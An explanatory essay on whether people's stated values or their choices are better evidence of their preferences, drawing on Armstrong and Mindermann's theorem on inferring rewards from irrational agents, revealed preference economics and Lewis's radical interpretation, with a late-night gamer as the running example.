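# Self-reports and stated values as evidence about what people prefer

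## Why a person's choices do not settle what the person values

People who study human values have two main kinds of evidence, what people do and what people say, and the two often conflict. A man tells his doctor that his health comes first but keeps smoking. A survey respondent ranks the environment above cheap flights and then books the cheap flight. Economists have argued for most of a century about which to believe, and artificial intelligence researchers faced the same question when they began to build systems that learn what people want and act on it. One common answer is to trust what people say over what they choose, because choices are full of mistakes.

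Someone who plays video games until two every morning and goes to work tired may like the games more than she dislikes the tiredness, in which case she is arranging her evenings well. Or she may want to sleep but be bad at stopping. Her behavior is the same in both cases, but a friend who wanted to help would buy her a better headset in the first case and hide her headset in the second.

The same ambiguity arises in sleep research, where a record of bedtimes would look the same for people who stay up late for different reasons. *Why we postpone sleep* describes a qualitative study in which Nauts and colleagues sorted these reasons. Some people stay up on purpose to regain some freedom at the end of the day, and some lose track of time. Others delay going to bed strategically, which may fit people with insomnia who dread lying awake.

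### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) stated this ambiguity as a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which they published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2018. They approached the problem through inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer what someone wants from their behavior. Their argument requires three objects.

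A *policy* π describes what a person would do or say in every situation. A *reward function* R describes what the person values by assigning a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. A *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all the person's skill, bias and error. A planner–reward pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the observed policy if p(R) = π, meaning that a person with those values and that way of deciding would behave exactly as this person does.

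At least two pairs of reward function and planner fit the gamer's choices. In one, the reward function assigns a high value to late games and the planner is competent. In the other, the reward function assigns a high value to sleep, but the planner selects whatever is immediately tempting.

Watching her for longer may not settle what she values. If she installs an app that blocks the game at eleven, observers will usually infer that she wants to sleep, and they will usually be right. But installing the app is also part of her policy, and it too has more than one explanation. She may value the feeling of having tried, or her planning may go wrong when she opens the app store. These explanations are far-fetched, but the observations don't rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume that the observer already has perfect knowledge of the policy and the environment, so further watching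 could add nothing. Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. Doubling every reward doesn't change the order of preferences, and seeing a perfectly rational person in enough different environments removes some uncertainty, but the ambiguity that comes from unknown irrationality may remain.

They prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof, which they call trivial, is to pick the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Suppose the gamer values only collecting stamps. Everything she does is compatible with this if her planner turns any values into "play until two."

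For someone who only wants to predict her, none of this matters, since all compatible pairs predict the same behaviour. The trouble starts when someone wants to find her preferences in order to satisfy them, a different purpose, as Armstrong stresses in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. Define regret as the gap between the best result available under a reward function and the result that a course of action gets. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a proof by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy a helper follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible:

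max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

A helper who has not narrowed down R cannot rule that case out. Even a nearly correct reward function can be dangerous if someone pursues it hard enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a railway junction where two switches allow four outcomes. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a crash, at 0. An automated controller that assigns the same values to the first three but 1.0 to the crash will set the switches to cause the crash.

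### Why simpler explanations do not win

A planner that returns the same behaviour for any values looks like a cheat. Scientists usually deal with cheats of this kind by preferring the simpler hypothesis, and one might hope that the sensible account of the gamer is also the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested that hope with Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the simplicity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their answer turns on three "degenerate" pairs, all compatible with any policy one likes:

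- The planner returns π regardless of the reward function, and the reward function is zero everywhere. The gamer wants nothing at all and runs through a fixed routine.
- The planner is greedy, meaning that it picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 to whatever she in fact does and 0 to everything else. The gamer is perfectly rational and wants precisely the life she has, tiredness included.
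- The planner picks the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. She hates each thing she does and unfailingly chooses what she hates most.

No sensible person believes any of these, but they take little code to write down. For any compatible pair, even the shortest, applying the planner to the reward function yields π in one short step. A few more lines of code turn π into a function that ignores its input and returns π, or one that scores an action by whether it matches π. So each degenerate pair is longer than the shortest compatible pair by at most a small constant number of bits, c. A common way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of length. Under that rule, a degenerate pair has at worst 2^c times less weight than the shortest pair, and no amount of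 evidence about the gamer increases that penalty.

A related trick does more damage. For any planner p, define its negative −p as the planner that flips the sign of a reward function and then proceeds as p would: −p(R) = p(−R). Now reverse both halves of a pair. The two minus signs cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

The gamer might want sleep and plan badly, but she might equally want to avoid sleep and have a planner that reverses her values before making the same errors. Her behaviour is identical in both cases, and the programs differ by a couple of minus signs. A helper who picked the first pair of values and planner would get her to bed, while one who picked the reversed pair would keep her up. Every such pair, including the true one, has a reversed version that produces the same behaviour.

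### How much of this is proof

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the compatibility theorem outright. They also prove that the degenerate pairs lie close to the minimum complexity and that a pair and its negative have comparable complexity, but these two results require what they call a "reasonable" description language. A program's length depends on the language, and one could design a language in which the sensible account of the gamer is the single character 0 and all rival accounts run to millions of lines. They exclude such languages by requiring that the basic steps above (apply a planner, flip two signs, and so on) add at most c to the length of a description, where c seems intuitively low. Ordinary programming languages plausibly qualify. They acknowledge that what counts as reasonable in general is an open problem.

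When Rohin Shah introduced Armstrong's plain-language version of the argument, he cautioned that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to every technique that machine learning uses to favour simple models. An appendix to the paper extends the result to measures that also count running time, but gives only a sketch of the proof.

They also conjecture, on the basis of qualitative arguments, that the pair people would endorse is *more* complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible pair has to encode the size of every bias, including the fact that an arbitrary number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and experimental subjects have changed their minds about which answer was the rational one. Philosophers have long looked for a simple recipe without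 finding one.

This is the weakest part of the case. Human behaviour is itself enormously complex, so the sensible pair can be complex without being more complex than the behaviour it explains. It might be the simplest way to generate that behaviour. But its negative would differ in complexity by only a few bits, so the sign symmetry would hold even if the conjecture is false.

Narrower results suggest that excluding absurd planners and assuming a realistic psychology would reduce the problem but not remove it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied people who discount the future hyperbolically and so give too much weight to immediate rewards. This is a fair description of someone who at noon plans to go to bed early and at midnight wants one more round. They found that behaviour generally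 does not reveal enough about such a person's reward function to identify the policy that would serve it best. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) notes that several economic models of imperfectly rational choice allow more than one interpretation even when the analyst sees a choice from every possible menu.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, modelled a person who learns by trial and error which option pays off but misperceives successes and failures at a fixed rate. Her choices follow the same probabilities as those of someone who perceives outcomes correctly but faces different odds, so an observer who sees only the choices can only guess which of the two she is. If the misperception depends on what she already believes, as in confirmation bias, an observer can detect it by making her favoured option fail repeatedly. The researchers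 leave open whether an observer could detect it by watching alone. These results show that a plausible theory of error is not yet enough to determine what a person values from her choices, though they do not imply, as the general theorem does, that she might value anything.

### Normative assumptions

People nonetheless judge what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that they must share *normative assumptions*, which favour one compatible planner–reward pair over another and cannot be derived from observation. An example is "When she says she regrets it, believe her." If the gamer groans at seven that she should have gone to bed, this assumption treats her groan as evidence against the view that she valued the games more than sleep.

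In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong uses a case about prices to show how much our interpretation of choices depends on normative assumptions. People who have just heard a high random number offer more for a product than people who have heard a low one, and nearly everyone treats this anchoring effect as a bias. If the seller instead compliments some buyers and insults others, and the complimented buyers pay more, that looks less like an error. If the exchange is also broadcast to the public, paying less to someone who insults you seems perfectly rational. The pattern of behaviour is much the same in all three versions. Observers judge it differently because of their views about which circumstances ought to matter to a buyer, and they can't get those views from the buyer's choices alone.

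A commenter on Armstrong's plain-language version objected that the assumptions needed are easy to find. If a man in his kitchen picks up a knife and makes a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, that alone seems to rule out a vast number of absurd reward functions. Armstrong agreed that a few such constraints remove the degenerate pairs, but denied that they lead to a safe or reasonable answer, because so many other wrong pairs remain that excluding them amounts to specifying the right one by hand. Neither side proved its point. But the kitchen example works only if we assume that a man who makes a sandwich wanted one, so it supports the claim that some such assumption is necessary.

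Even an observer who could see a person's mental processes would need assumptions to infer what the person values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he holds the better cards. An observer who could read her mental program and found a step that estimates the odds from the cards would conclude that she wants the money. But that conclusion relies on the further assumption that the step represents what its label suggests.

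The economist Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference derives what people want from what they choose by assuming that they choose rationally, which is a normative assumption about the planner. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that even if people are rational, conclusions about well-being need something beyond observed choices. Many behavioural economists doubt that people are rational and favour treating choices that violate defensible principles of rationality as mistakes, then reconstructing what the person would have chosen without the distortion. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* examines this method critically. Applying it to the gamer requires someone to decide whether the distortion occurs at midnight, when she wants another round, or at noon, when she imagines that she will not want one.

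### What people say about themselves

An obvious way to find out what a person values is to ask her. A *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from a person's choices. A *stated preference* is one that the person reports in words, on a scale or as an answer to a hypothetical question. *Self-report* is the wider term and covers any statement people make about their own values, wants, reasons or intentions. Speech is also behaviour, and so part of the policy, but it has an advantage over other behaviour. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) observes that researchers who ask about choices are not limited to situations that actually occur. It also warns that treating stated choices as if they were actual ones may not be credible.

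Self-reports differ a good deal in what they are about, and evidence for or against one kind does not automatically carry over to another.

| Kind of self-report | What the gamer might say | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| General value | "My health matters a lot to me." | What she cares about, in no particular situation |
| Ranking | "Sleep first, then friends, then games." | The order of several goods |
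| Hypothetical choice | "I'd pay five pounds a month for an app that made me stop." | What she would do in a situation she is not in |
| Intention | "I'll be in bed by eleven tomorrow." | Her own future behaviour |
| Reason | "I stay up because it's the only time I have to myself." | The cause of her behaviour |
| Instruction | "Switch off the router at eleven, even if I complain." | What someone else should do for her |

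Rankings and statements of general value bear most directly on the reward function. A reason is partly a claim about the planner, and the instruction about the router comes close to a full planner–reward pair because it implies that the gamer wants sleep and expects to choose badly. Researchers rely on intentions when they classify behaviour as a failure, though intentions are easy to overlook as evidence about values because they look like plain forecasts. *The relationship between perceived stress and bedtime procrastination among Chinese college students* defines bedtime procrastination as frequently failing to go to bed at the intended time when no outside circumstance prevents it. By this definition, whether the gamer procrastinates depends on when she meant to go to bed.

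## The claim that statements should override choices

On Sunday afternoon the gamer tells a friend that sleep matters more to her than games. That night she plays until 2 a.m., as she has on most nights this year. Many people would side with her statement over her choice, but they could mean four different things by that.

The strongest version of the claim is that people's statements *define* their values. On this view, the gamer values whatever she says she values, so she can't be wrong about her values, and her late nights aren't evidence about them. If she never mentions sleep, there is no fact about how much she values it.

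Under the *override* claim, she has values whether or not she talks about them. Her statements are evidence about those values, and they override her choices whenever the two conflict. She might be wrong about herself, but her late nights could never show it. Her choices still count where she has said nothing, so if she has never compared chess with racing games, her friend may look at which she plays.

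A weaker claim is that statements deserve extra weight, so that one statement counts for more than one choice but enough choices can outweigh it. Suppose the friend starts out undecided. He thinks her statement is ten times as likely if she values sleep more than games, and each late night is twice as likely if she values games more than sleep. After three late nights the odds are 10 to 8 in favour of sleep, and after four they are 16 to 10 in favour of games. It is doubtful whether he should keep doubling the odds for each further late night. If a single bad habit produces all her late nights, he learns little from the fortieth that he didn't learn from the first.

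The weakest claim uses statements only for *tie-breaking*, to decide between hypotheses that fit her choices equally well. If the observer assumes that she decides rationally, her statements make very little difference, because her late nights already imply that she prefers games. But if the observer allows any planner (any way of turning preferences into choices), every reward function can fit her choices equally well, and only her statement can decide between them. How much influence tie-breaking gives to statements therefore depends on which errors the observer is willing to attribute to her.

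### Five premises

An argument for the override claim needs something like the following premises:

1. The gamer has a preference between sleep and games before anyone asks her.
2. She can tell what it is.
3. She can put it into words that her listener decodes correctly.
4. She means those words as a true report.
5. Where her statement and her choice conflict, the choice is the mistake.

Therefore her friend should go by the statement when the two conflict.

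If premises 1 to 4 hold, the friend knows what she prefers. Premise 5 still doesn't follow, because a choice that goes against a true statement isn't always an error. She may be staying for the last match because she promised her teammates, even though she would prefer not to. She may have changed her mind between Sunday afternoon and midnight. Or she may have been talking about most nights, and tonight is a tournament final, so her choice doesn't conflict with what she said. In all three cases her statement was true when she made it, but a friend would be wrong to switch off her router.

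The override claim allows no exceptions, so all five premises must hold in every conflict between a statement and a choice. If, for illustration, each held in 90 per cent of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold together in only 59 per cent. The extra-weight claim can be true even if the premises sometimes fail, as long as statements are the more reliable guide overall. For tie-breaking, statements only need to be right more often than chance. The definitional claim doesn't use the argument. If stating a preference creates it, the gamer has no prior preference to misjudge or misreport, but she also could never lie about her values or discover them.

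### Economists who rely on choices

The oldest opposition to all four claims comes from revealed preference theory in economics. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) distinguishes three things that go by this name. One is a research programme, which Samuelson began in 1938 because most economists thought nobody could measure utility. He wanted to derive the restrictions that utility theory places on consumer demand from observable choices alone. Houthakker completed the derivation in 1950, and in 1967 Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite set of choices. An economist could use these tools and still take what people say into account.

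Beck's other two versions give verbal reports a smaller role. The epistemological thesis is that economists should consider only evidence about choices, which excludes verbal reports. The ontological thesis is that a preference is simply a pattern in choices, so saying that the gamer prefers games to sleep means that she picks games when she could sleep.

The ontological thesis is the reverse of the definitional claim, and it also prevents one kind of evidence from correcting the other. But its defenders apply it only to economics. Beck imagines one of them telling a waiter that she prefers red wine to white. She can mean what anyone else would mean, because she uses "preference" to refer to a pattern in choices only when she is doing economics. By the same reasoning, the defender could believe the gamer who says she would rather sleep.

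*The Case for Mindless Economics* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) takes the strictest position. It argues that economics should predict how choices respond to changes in incentives and opportunities, and that economic models should exclude anything that bears on how people choose but not on what they choose. This approach is reasonable for predicting how the gamer will spend her evenings, but it gives little guidance to a friend deciding whether to help her stop.

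The economist Amartya Sen objected to inferring preferences from choices at all. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) and again in *Rational Fools* (1977), he argued that the approach presumes too little, because there are sources of information about preference and welfare other than choice, and too much, because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations. The person's own welfare may be only one of these, as when the gamer keeps her promise to her teammates. Sen also pointed out that an egoist and an altruist will both appear to maximise their own utility, provided that each chooses consistently.

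A second objection is that people sometimes choose things because of mistaken beliefs. Beck borrows the case of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado. Anyone who inferred from this that Sam likes spoonfuls of wasabi would predict her next meal badly, and could have avoided the error by asking her. The philosopher Daniel Hausman concludes that preferences are mental states, which lead to choices only in combination with beliefs. He adds that people also have preferences about things they don't get to choose, such as who wins an election.

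Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) concedes part of this. She accepts that economists must refer to mental states when they describe a person's options, so Sam's option would be "eat what seems to be avocado." But she denies that this undermines a behavioural reading of preference itself. Her defence may well succeed, but an economist who adopts it has to find out what Sam thought was on the spoon, and asking is an obvious way to do that. The economist would then be using what Sam says as evidence about beliefs, even if they still refuse to treat it as evidence about preferences.

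Critics also dispute whether revealed preferences can explain choices. If a preference is only a pattern in choices, they say, it can't cause them. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that the critics rely on the wrong view of explanation. She recommends the view that scientists explain things by bringing many facts under a few general patterns. If she is right, economists would have a better account of why the gamer stays up, but the gamer's friend still wouldn't know whether to stop her.

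None of the critics' arguments shows that statements should override choices. Sen adds other sources of information to choice but doesn't rank them above it. Hausman's position is hard to reconcile with the override claim. He takes preferences in economics to be "total subjective comparative evaluations," rankings that include everything relevant to a choice except beliefs and constraints. In that model, a gamer who stays up knowing that she could go to bed prefers to stay up, whatever she said on Sunday. "Sleep matters more to me" would describe only part of her ranking, such as how the two options compare for her health. Hausman treats the model as an idealisation with many counterexamples, and grants that most non-economists use the word "preference" differently. Still, someone can agree with him that choices and preferences are different things and reject premise 5.

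### Statements and choices in AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, took over much of this framework from economics. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the result "preferentist" and argue against it. Its most common model of human choice is Boltzmann rationality, which allows for random error. The probability that a person makes choice c is

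P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

Here E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the choice c, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, her probability of picking the best option approaches 1.

With two options, the odds that the gamer plays instead of sleeping are exp(β × (U_games − U_sleep)), where U is expected utility. If she plays on nine nights out of ten, the odds are 9, so β times the difference in utility is ln 9, or about 2.2. For any positive β, games must then have the higher utility. The model can treat one late night as a slip, but not a habit of staying up late. Anyone who uses the model has therefore rejected premise 5 for the gamer before hearing what she has to say. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the model partly because people make systematic errors, which random noise cannot explain.

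Researchers have extended the same formula to the comparisons people state, the reward functions they write down and ordinary sentences. A modeller who trusts statements more than choices could express the extra-weight claim mathematically by giving statements a higher β, though the formula doesn't determine how much higher it should be.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't want to replace choices with statements, though. They argue that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, which casts doubt on premise 1, since the gamer may have worked out her ranking only when her friend asked for it. They think an AI assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant, negotiated by the people with a stake in it, instead of trying to match her preferences. Such an assistant would presumably still consider what she says, but more for her reasons than for her ranking. For example,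 it would learn more from "I'm useless at work when I'm tired" than from "sleep first."

Armstrong thinks that statements and choices can both be wrong. In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a podcast interview, he locates preferences in people's internal models. A person's preference at a given moment is the option she thinks of as better, and when she knowingly lies, her words don't match her model. Sincere statements are therefore valuable evidence, but only about situations she has modelled. Most of these models cover a small part of the world, such as whether to invite a friend to a film. Armstrong's example of a situation they don't cover is an elected leader who starts to behave like an authoritarian. People may think that they should resist tyranny and also that they should put up with election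 results they dislike, and this case involves both. If they have never considered anything like it, he says, they don't yet have a preference about it.

### When the evidence stops agreeing

People's statements, choices and emotions often agree. Someone who regrets a late night will usually say so and try to avoid another. Armstrong argues that this agreement depends on ordinary conditions, and compares it to the weather in a town that has only bright sunny days and snowstorms. Air pressure, wind speed, cloud cover and temperature are so closely correlated there that any one can be used in place of the others. Once the town starts to get rain and cloudy days, the correlation can break down. Advanced AI could put people in equally new situations, and Armstrong thinks we should want some of these, such as a world without absolute poverty. He says it is a mistake to ask whether to follow statements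 or regret in such a situation, because both may have stopped tracking what they used to.

Suppose a pill could replace sleep. The gamer has said that sleep comes first, but she chooses games, and the pill would remove her regret along with her tiredness. We can't tell from her statement whether she valued sleep itself or only being rested, because she never had to distinguish them. A friend who followed the override claim to the letter would still send her to bed, even though the pill would leave her rested.

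Each kind of evidence also fails in ordinary life. Some of the Chicago White Sox were trying to lose in 1919, so anyone who inferred from their playing baseball that they wanted to win would have been wrong. Few people expect honest statements of value in a courtroom or a political debate, and people watch horror films to be frightened. We are fairly good at spotting such exceptions, but nobody has turned this skill into a formal rule that a machine could apply. People also disagree about some of the cases. For example, some economists deny that mental illness exists. Armstrong concludes that researchers need a theory of what human values are before they can say which evidence to trust, and when.

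One critic asked why this should apply to procedures in which idealised people think at length, in good conditions, about what they value, since such a procedure would surely track human values if anything did. Armstrong answered that these people might give in to social pressure or change in ways that nobody foresaw. Since we can describe these failures from the outside, he said, the procedure's output can't be the definition of human values. The same reply works against the claim that statements define values. We can describe how the gamer might misstate her values, which would make no sense if her values were whatever she said.

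Another critic proposed combining several methods that fail in different ways, arguing that the average of fifty untrained guessers is often more accurate than one expert forecaster. Armstrong agreed that several methods might do better, but asked what would count as a failure without a theory of what they were trying to measure. His worry seems right in unfamiliar conditions, because averaging helps most when errors are independent, and these methods could all go wrong together. The critic's proposal is sensible in ordinary conditions, but anyone who adopts it has given up the claim that statements should override choices, since an average that includes the gamer's choices can contradict what she says.

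## Speech as one more kind of behaviour

Telling her friend that sleep matters more was also something the gamer did, so any account of her preferences has to explain it along with her late nights. If the rival accounts that fit her choices can explain her words just as easily, her words don't break the tie between them.

This objection has four premises:

1. Saying something is an action.
2. A person's policy therefore includes everything she would ever say, even her answers to questions that nobody will ask.
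3. The observer in the theorem of Armstrong and Mindermann already knows the whole policy.
4. Every compatible planner–reward pair yields exactly that policy.

It follows that no transcript, however long, favours one compatible pair over another.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't discuss conversation in their proof, but their set-up allows for it, since a situation can include everything that has happened so far. The situation could be "her friend has just asked for the third time whether she would rather sleep", and the action could be answering yes.

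The record contains only the sounds she makes. We have to infer what she means by them, and philosophers have long argued about how anyone could do that. Premise 1 is therefore not a trick, even though a sentence, unlike a late night, means something.

### How the absurd accounts explain her words

The three degenerate pairs explain what she said on Sunday as easily as what she did that night. If she runs through a fixed routine, saying "sleep matters more to me" is part of the routine. If she wants exactly what she does, she valued saying those words, whether or not she sleeps. If she always chooses what she hates most, she hated saying them more than anything else she could have said. Each account would explain a "yes" in the same way if her friend asked whether she meant it.

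The reversed pair is more troubling because it does give her a preference about sleep. Suppose she actually prefers sleep, likes being honest with her friend and is bad at stopping. In the reversed version, she prefers games and would like to tell him so, but her planner flips her values before acting on them. At midnight the flip and her weakness cancel out, so she plays games, as she wants to. In conversation she has no weakness to cancel the flip, so she says the opposite of what she wants to say. If the reversed version were true, a friend who believed her would be wrong every time she talked about her values.

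### A sword or a phone

Armstrong works through a small case in *Normative assumptions*, the first of two posts with that name. A person has a 50 per cent chance of receiving a sword (s) and a 50 per cent chance of receiving an iPhone (i). She then says either "I'm happy with my gift" (h) or "I'm unhappy with my gift" (¬h). Her reward function has four terms:

R = α(s − i) + β(h − ¬h) + γ(h − ¬h | s) + δ(h − ¬h | i)

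Each Greek letter stands for a number, which may be negative:

- α is how much more she values the sword than the phone.
- β is how much more she values saying that she is happy than saying that she is unhappy, whichever gift she has.
- γ is the additional value of saying that she is happy if she has the sword.
- δ is the additional value of saying so if she has the phone.

The last three terms treat her sentences as pure acts, with no meaning of their own.

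Suppose she says that she is happy when she gets the sword and unhappy when she gets the phone. Armstrong considers only two planners, a fully rational one, p, and its negative, −p, which always picks the worse option. If she is rational, saying "happy" must be worth at least as much to her as saying "unhappy" when she has the sword, and at most as much when she has the phone:

β + γ ≥ 0 and β + δ ≤ 0, or equivalently γ ≥ −β ≥ δ

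If she is anti-rational, the signs turn round:

γ ≤ −β ≤ δ

Neither condition contains α, because chance picks the gift and she decides only what to say. Her words, taken purely as behaviour, therefore reveal nothing about which gift she wanted. Setting β to 0, and γ and δ to 1 or −1, gives four people who would all say the same things:

| Planner | γ and δ | α | What she is doing |
|---|---|---|---|
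| Rational | 1 and −1 | Positive | She wants the sword and says so |
| Rational | 1 and −1 | Negative | She wants the phone, tries to hide it and succeeds |
| Anti-rational | −1 and 1 | Positive | She wants the sword, tries to hide it and fails |
| Anti-rational | −1 and 1 | Negative | She wants the phone and tries to say so, but says the opposite |

Armstrong now adds a normative assumption, that people's expressions of regret carry true information about what they value. This requires α to be at least 0, which rules out the two people who wanted the phone. It doesn't rule out the failed liar, who wanted the sword and meant to lie about it, but failed and so told the truth.

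A friend choosing her next present could ignore the difference between the two remaining interpretations, since she wants a sword under both. But if he mistook her for a failed liar, he would go wrong when he relied on anything else she did. He would help her lie better, and if she picked out one sword in a shop, he would buy her a different one.

Armstrong then lets her take steps to raise or lower her chance of getting the sword. If she later says that she wanted it, the observer can conclude that she is rational if she tried to get it and anti-rational if she tried to avoid it. A mixed planner, which is good at getting things and bad at talking about them or the reverse, could also have made these two decisions about what to do and what to say, but that explanation is more complex. So a preference for simple explanations, which was useless on its own, begins to help once an assumption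 has been added, especially if the observer repeats the experiment with variations.

This works for people whose words and actions agree, but the gamer's words and actions conflict. If she told the truth about sleep, she acts against her own wishes every midnight. Most people would think she is bad at stopping and good at talking. The other possibility is that she is bad at both, and was trying to hide her wish for sleep but failed. The second planner is simpler, so in this small model simplicity favours the wrong account in exactly the cases where her friend has to choose between her words and her choices.

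Armstrong also has doubts about the assumption. "I'm happy with my gift" is weaker evidence of a speaker's preferences when she is thanking a beloved but formal relative who has just given it to her. Adding exceptions for such cases complicates the rule, and the more complicated it gets, the harder it is to tell a speaker's biases from her values. One commenter imagined a person who regrets every choice she makes, so her regrets carry no information.

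### Labelling the lies

One possible fix is to train the observer to discount some statements, using a large collection in which people have marked the lies and half-truths. Armstrong argues in the second *Normative assumptions* post that these labels are human statements too. Someone who says "I am not racist" may be misleading her listeners, and she may mislead them again when she says she was telling the truth. If other people do the labelling, the system uses one group's biases to judge another's.

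Researchers can sometimes use evidence, not just opinion, to label a statement as a lie. If a man says he spent Tuesday at home, for example, a train ticket might show that he was elsewhere. Researchers could train a lie detector on statements like that and then use it on statements about values. But they would have to assume that people show the same signs when they lie about what they want as when they lie about where they were, and they have no comparable record of what people want to test that assumption. Even a perfect lie detector would pass people who were sincerely wrong about themselves.

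Armstrong considers whether a procedure that learns from large numbers of statements, and from statements about those statements, could define human values. He thinks it would be somewhat useful but would probably fail very badly in unusual cases. He would rather researchers started with the emotions that people care about and the stories they tell about themselves. A system would learn to recognise these before interpreting people's answers and asking its own questions.

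Armstrong concedes that this is still learning from human answers, since people supply all the data and labels, but replies that some ways of using the answers work better than others, as in machine learning generally. That may be right, but it does not end the regress. Researchers can end it by deciding to trust some set of answers, as Armstrong does in the earlier post when he suggests asking people which expressions of regret are likely to be genuine and assuming that they answer correctly.

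### Solving for beliefs, desires and meanings

Philosophers have studied a harder version of this problem, in which the listener doesn't know the speaker's language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes how Donald Davidson, building on W. V. O. Quine, approached it. Davidson let the interpreter assume that a speaker holds certain sentences true on certain occasions. But she holds a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what she believes, and the interpreter knows neither. If she calls emeralds "blue," she may mean green by "blue" and be right about emeralds, or she may mean blue and be wrong. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter should make her as intelligible as possible. He thought either reading would work if the interpreter used it consistently, just as people can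 measure temperature in Fahrenheit or centigrade.

On Davidson's account, preferences and beliefs together explain action. A cook adds sage to a stew because she wants it to taste better and believes that sage will help. An interpreter who starts from nothing has to work out what she wants, what she believes and what her words mean, and changing one answer may require changing the others. When the gamer says that sleep matters more and then plays until two, her friend could decide that by "matters more" she means "is better for me," that she is wrong about herself, or that she prefers sleep but fails to act on it. If he decides the last, he might switch off her router. The comparison with temperature is less reassuring here, because temperature scales convert into each other without loss, while these readings call for different actions.

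The philosopher David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what he would do in other circumstances. From these facts she must work out his beliefs, desires and meanings. This is roughly the position of an observer who knows Karl's whole policy and can also see inside his head. Lewis proposed six principles that an interpretation should more or less satisfy:

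- **Charity:** Karl believes and desires what he ought to, by the interpreter's lights and allowing for his history.
- **Rationalization:** his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- **Truthfulness:** he takes part in a convention of speaking truthfully in his language.
- **Generativity:** the meanings of his sentences follow from a finite and preferably simple set of rules.
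- **Manifestation:** his dispositions to speak normally show what he believes.
- **Triangle:** his beliefs and desires are the same whether one states them in his language or in the interpreter's.

Truthfulness is about what Karl wants and expects when he talks. Suppose "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present. Then Karl wants not to shout it unless there is a lion, believes the people he talks to want the same, believes there is a lion when he hears the word, and believes they respond to it as he does. Manifestation links his words directly to his beliefs, except where he has some special reason for deception or secrecy. Lewis stated Manifestation only for beliefs. He thought there should be a similar principle for desires but didn't quite see how to state it. The override claim depends on something like that principle.

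Lewis reconstructed Davidson's approach as relying on Manifestation. The interpreter guesses Karl's beliefs using Charity, sets aside the occasions when he seems to have a reason to deceive, and takes what he would say on other occasions as a guide to what he believes. She then works out his meanings and beliefs together and infers his desires from everything he does. But what she learns about his desires may change which statements she considers deceptive, so she may have to start again. Lewis could only hope that her conclusions would stop changing after a few rounds. The gamer's friend has the same difficulty, because he needs to know whether the gamer wants to mislead him before he can decide whether to believe what she says she wants.

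Lewis was inclined to begin with beliefs and desires, using Charity and Rationalization, with Karl's speech "merely included along with all the rest of his behavior." The interpreter uses Truthfulness to find out what Karl's sentences mean only after settling what Karl believes and wants. Manifestation then follows automatically and adds nothing. On this method, the gamer's statement about sleep gets no special weight over her late nights as evidence of what she wants.

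Lewis's principles exclude the reversed gamer, because a planner that works against her desires leaves her without good reasons for what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann would class those principles as normative assumptions, but the two positions are closer than this suggests. Lewis held that such principles implicitly define belief and desire. Armstrong writes that normative assumptions are part of the definition of a person's reward function and do not merely help an observer to find it. (A commenter pointed out that this seems to take moral anti-realism for granted, the view that there are no independent facts about value.)

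Lewis and Armstrong disagree about how much the definition settles. Lewis said that if anyone proved that two quite different interpretations satisfied all the known principles perfectly, he would conclude that some principles were still missing. Armstrong thinks our values and the stories we tell about them are inconsistent and incomplete, and that different cultures would resolve them differently.

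Lewis might have agreed with Armstrong about the gamer. He accepted that when no interpretation satisfies all the principles, several compromises may be equally good, and he gave the confused desires of a compulsive thief as an example. The gamer, who plays every night but says she would rather sleep, is a similar case. There may be no fact about which she prefers, and if so, her friend can't discover one by asking her again.

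### Elliott's defence of Lewis

The philosopher Edward Elliott argues in *Radical Misinterpretation* that critics have mistaken Lewis for a kind of behaviourist, who thinks that having a desire is just behaving in a certain way. Lewis was partly to blame. He later called the 1974 paper too behaviouristic and explained that it began as a conversation with Davidson in which he granted too much. In a letter Elliott quotes, Lewis traced what he and Davidson shared to decision theory and the project of working out people's beliefs and desires from their choices between gambles.

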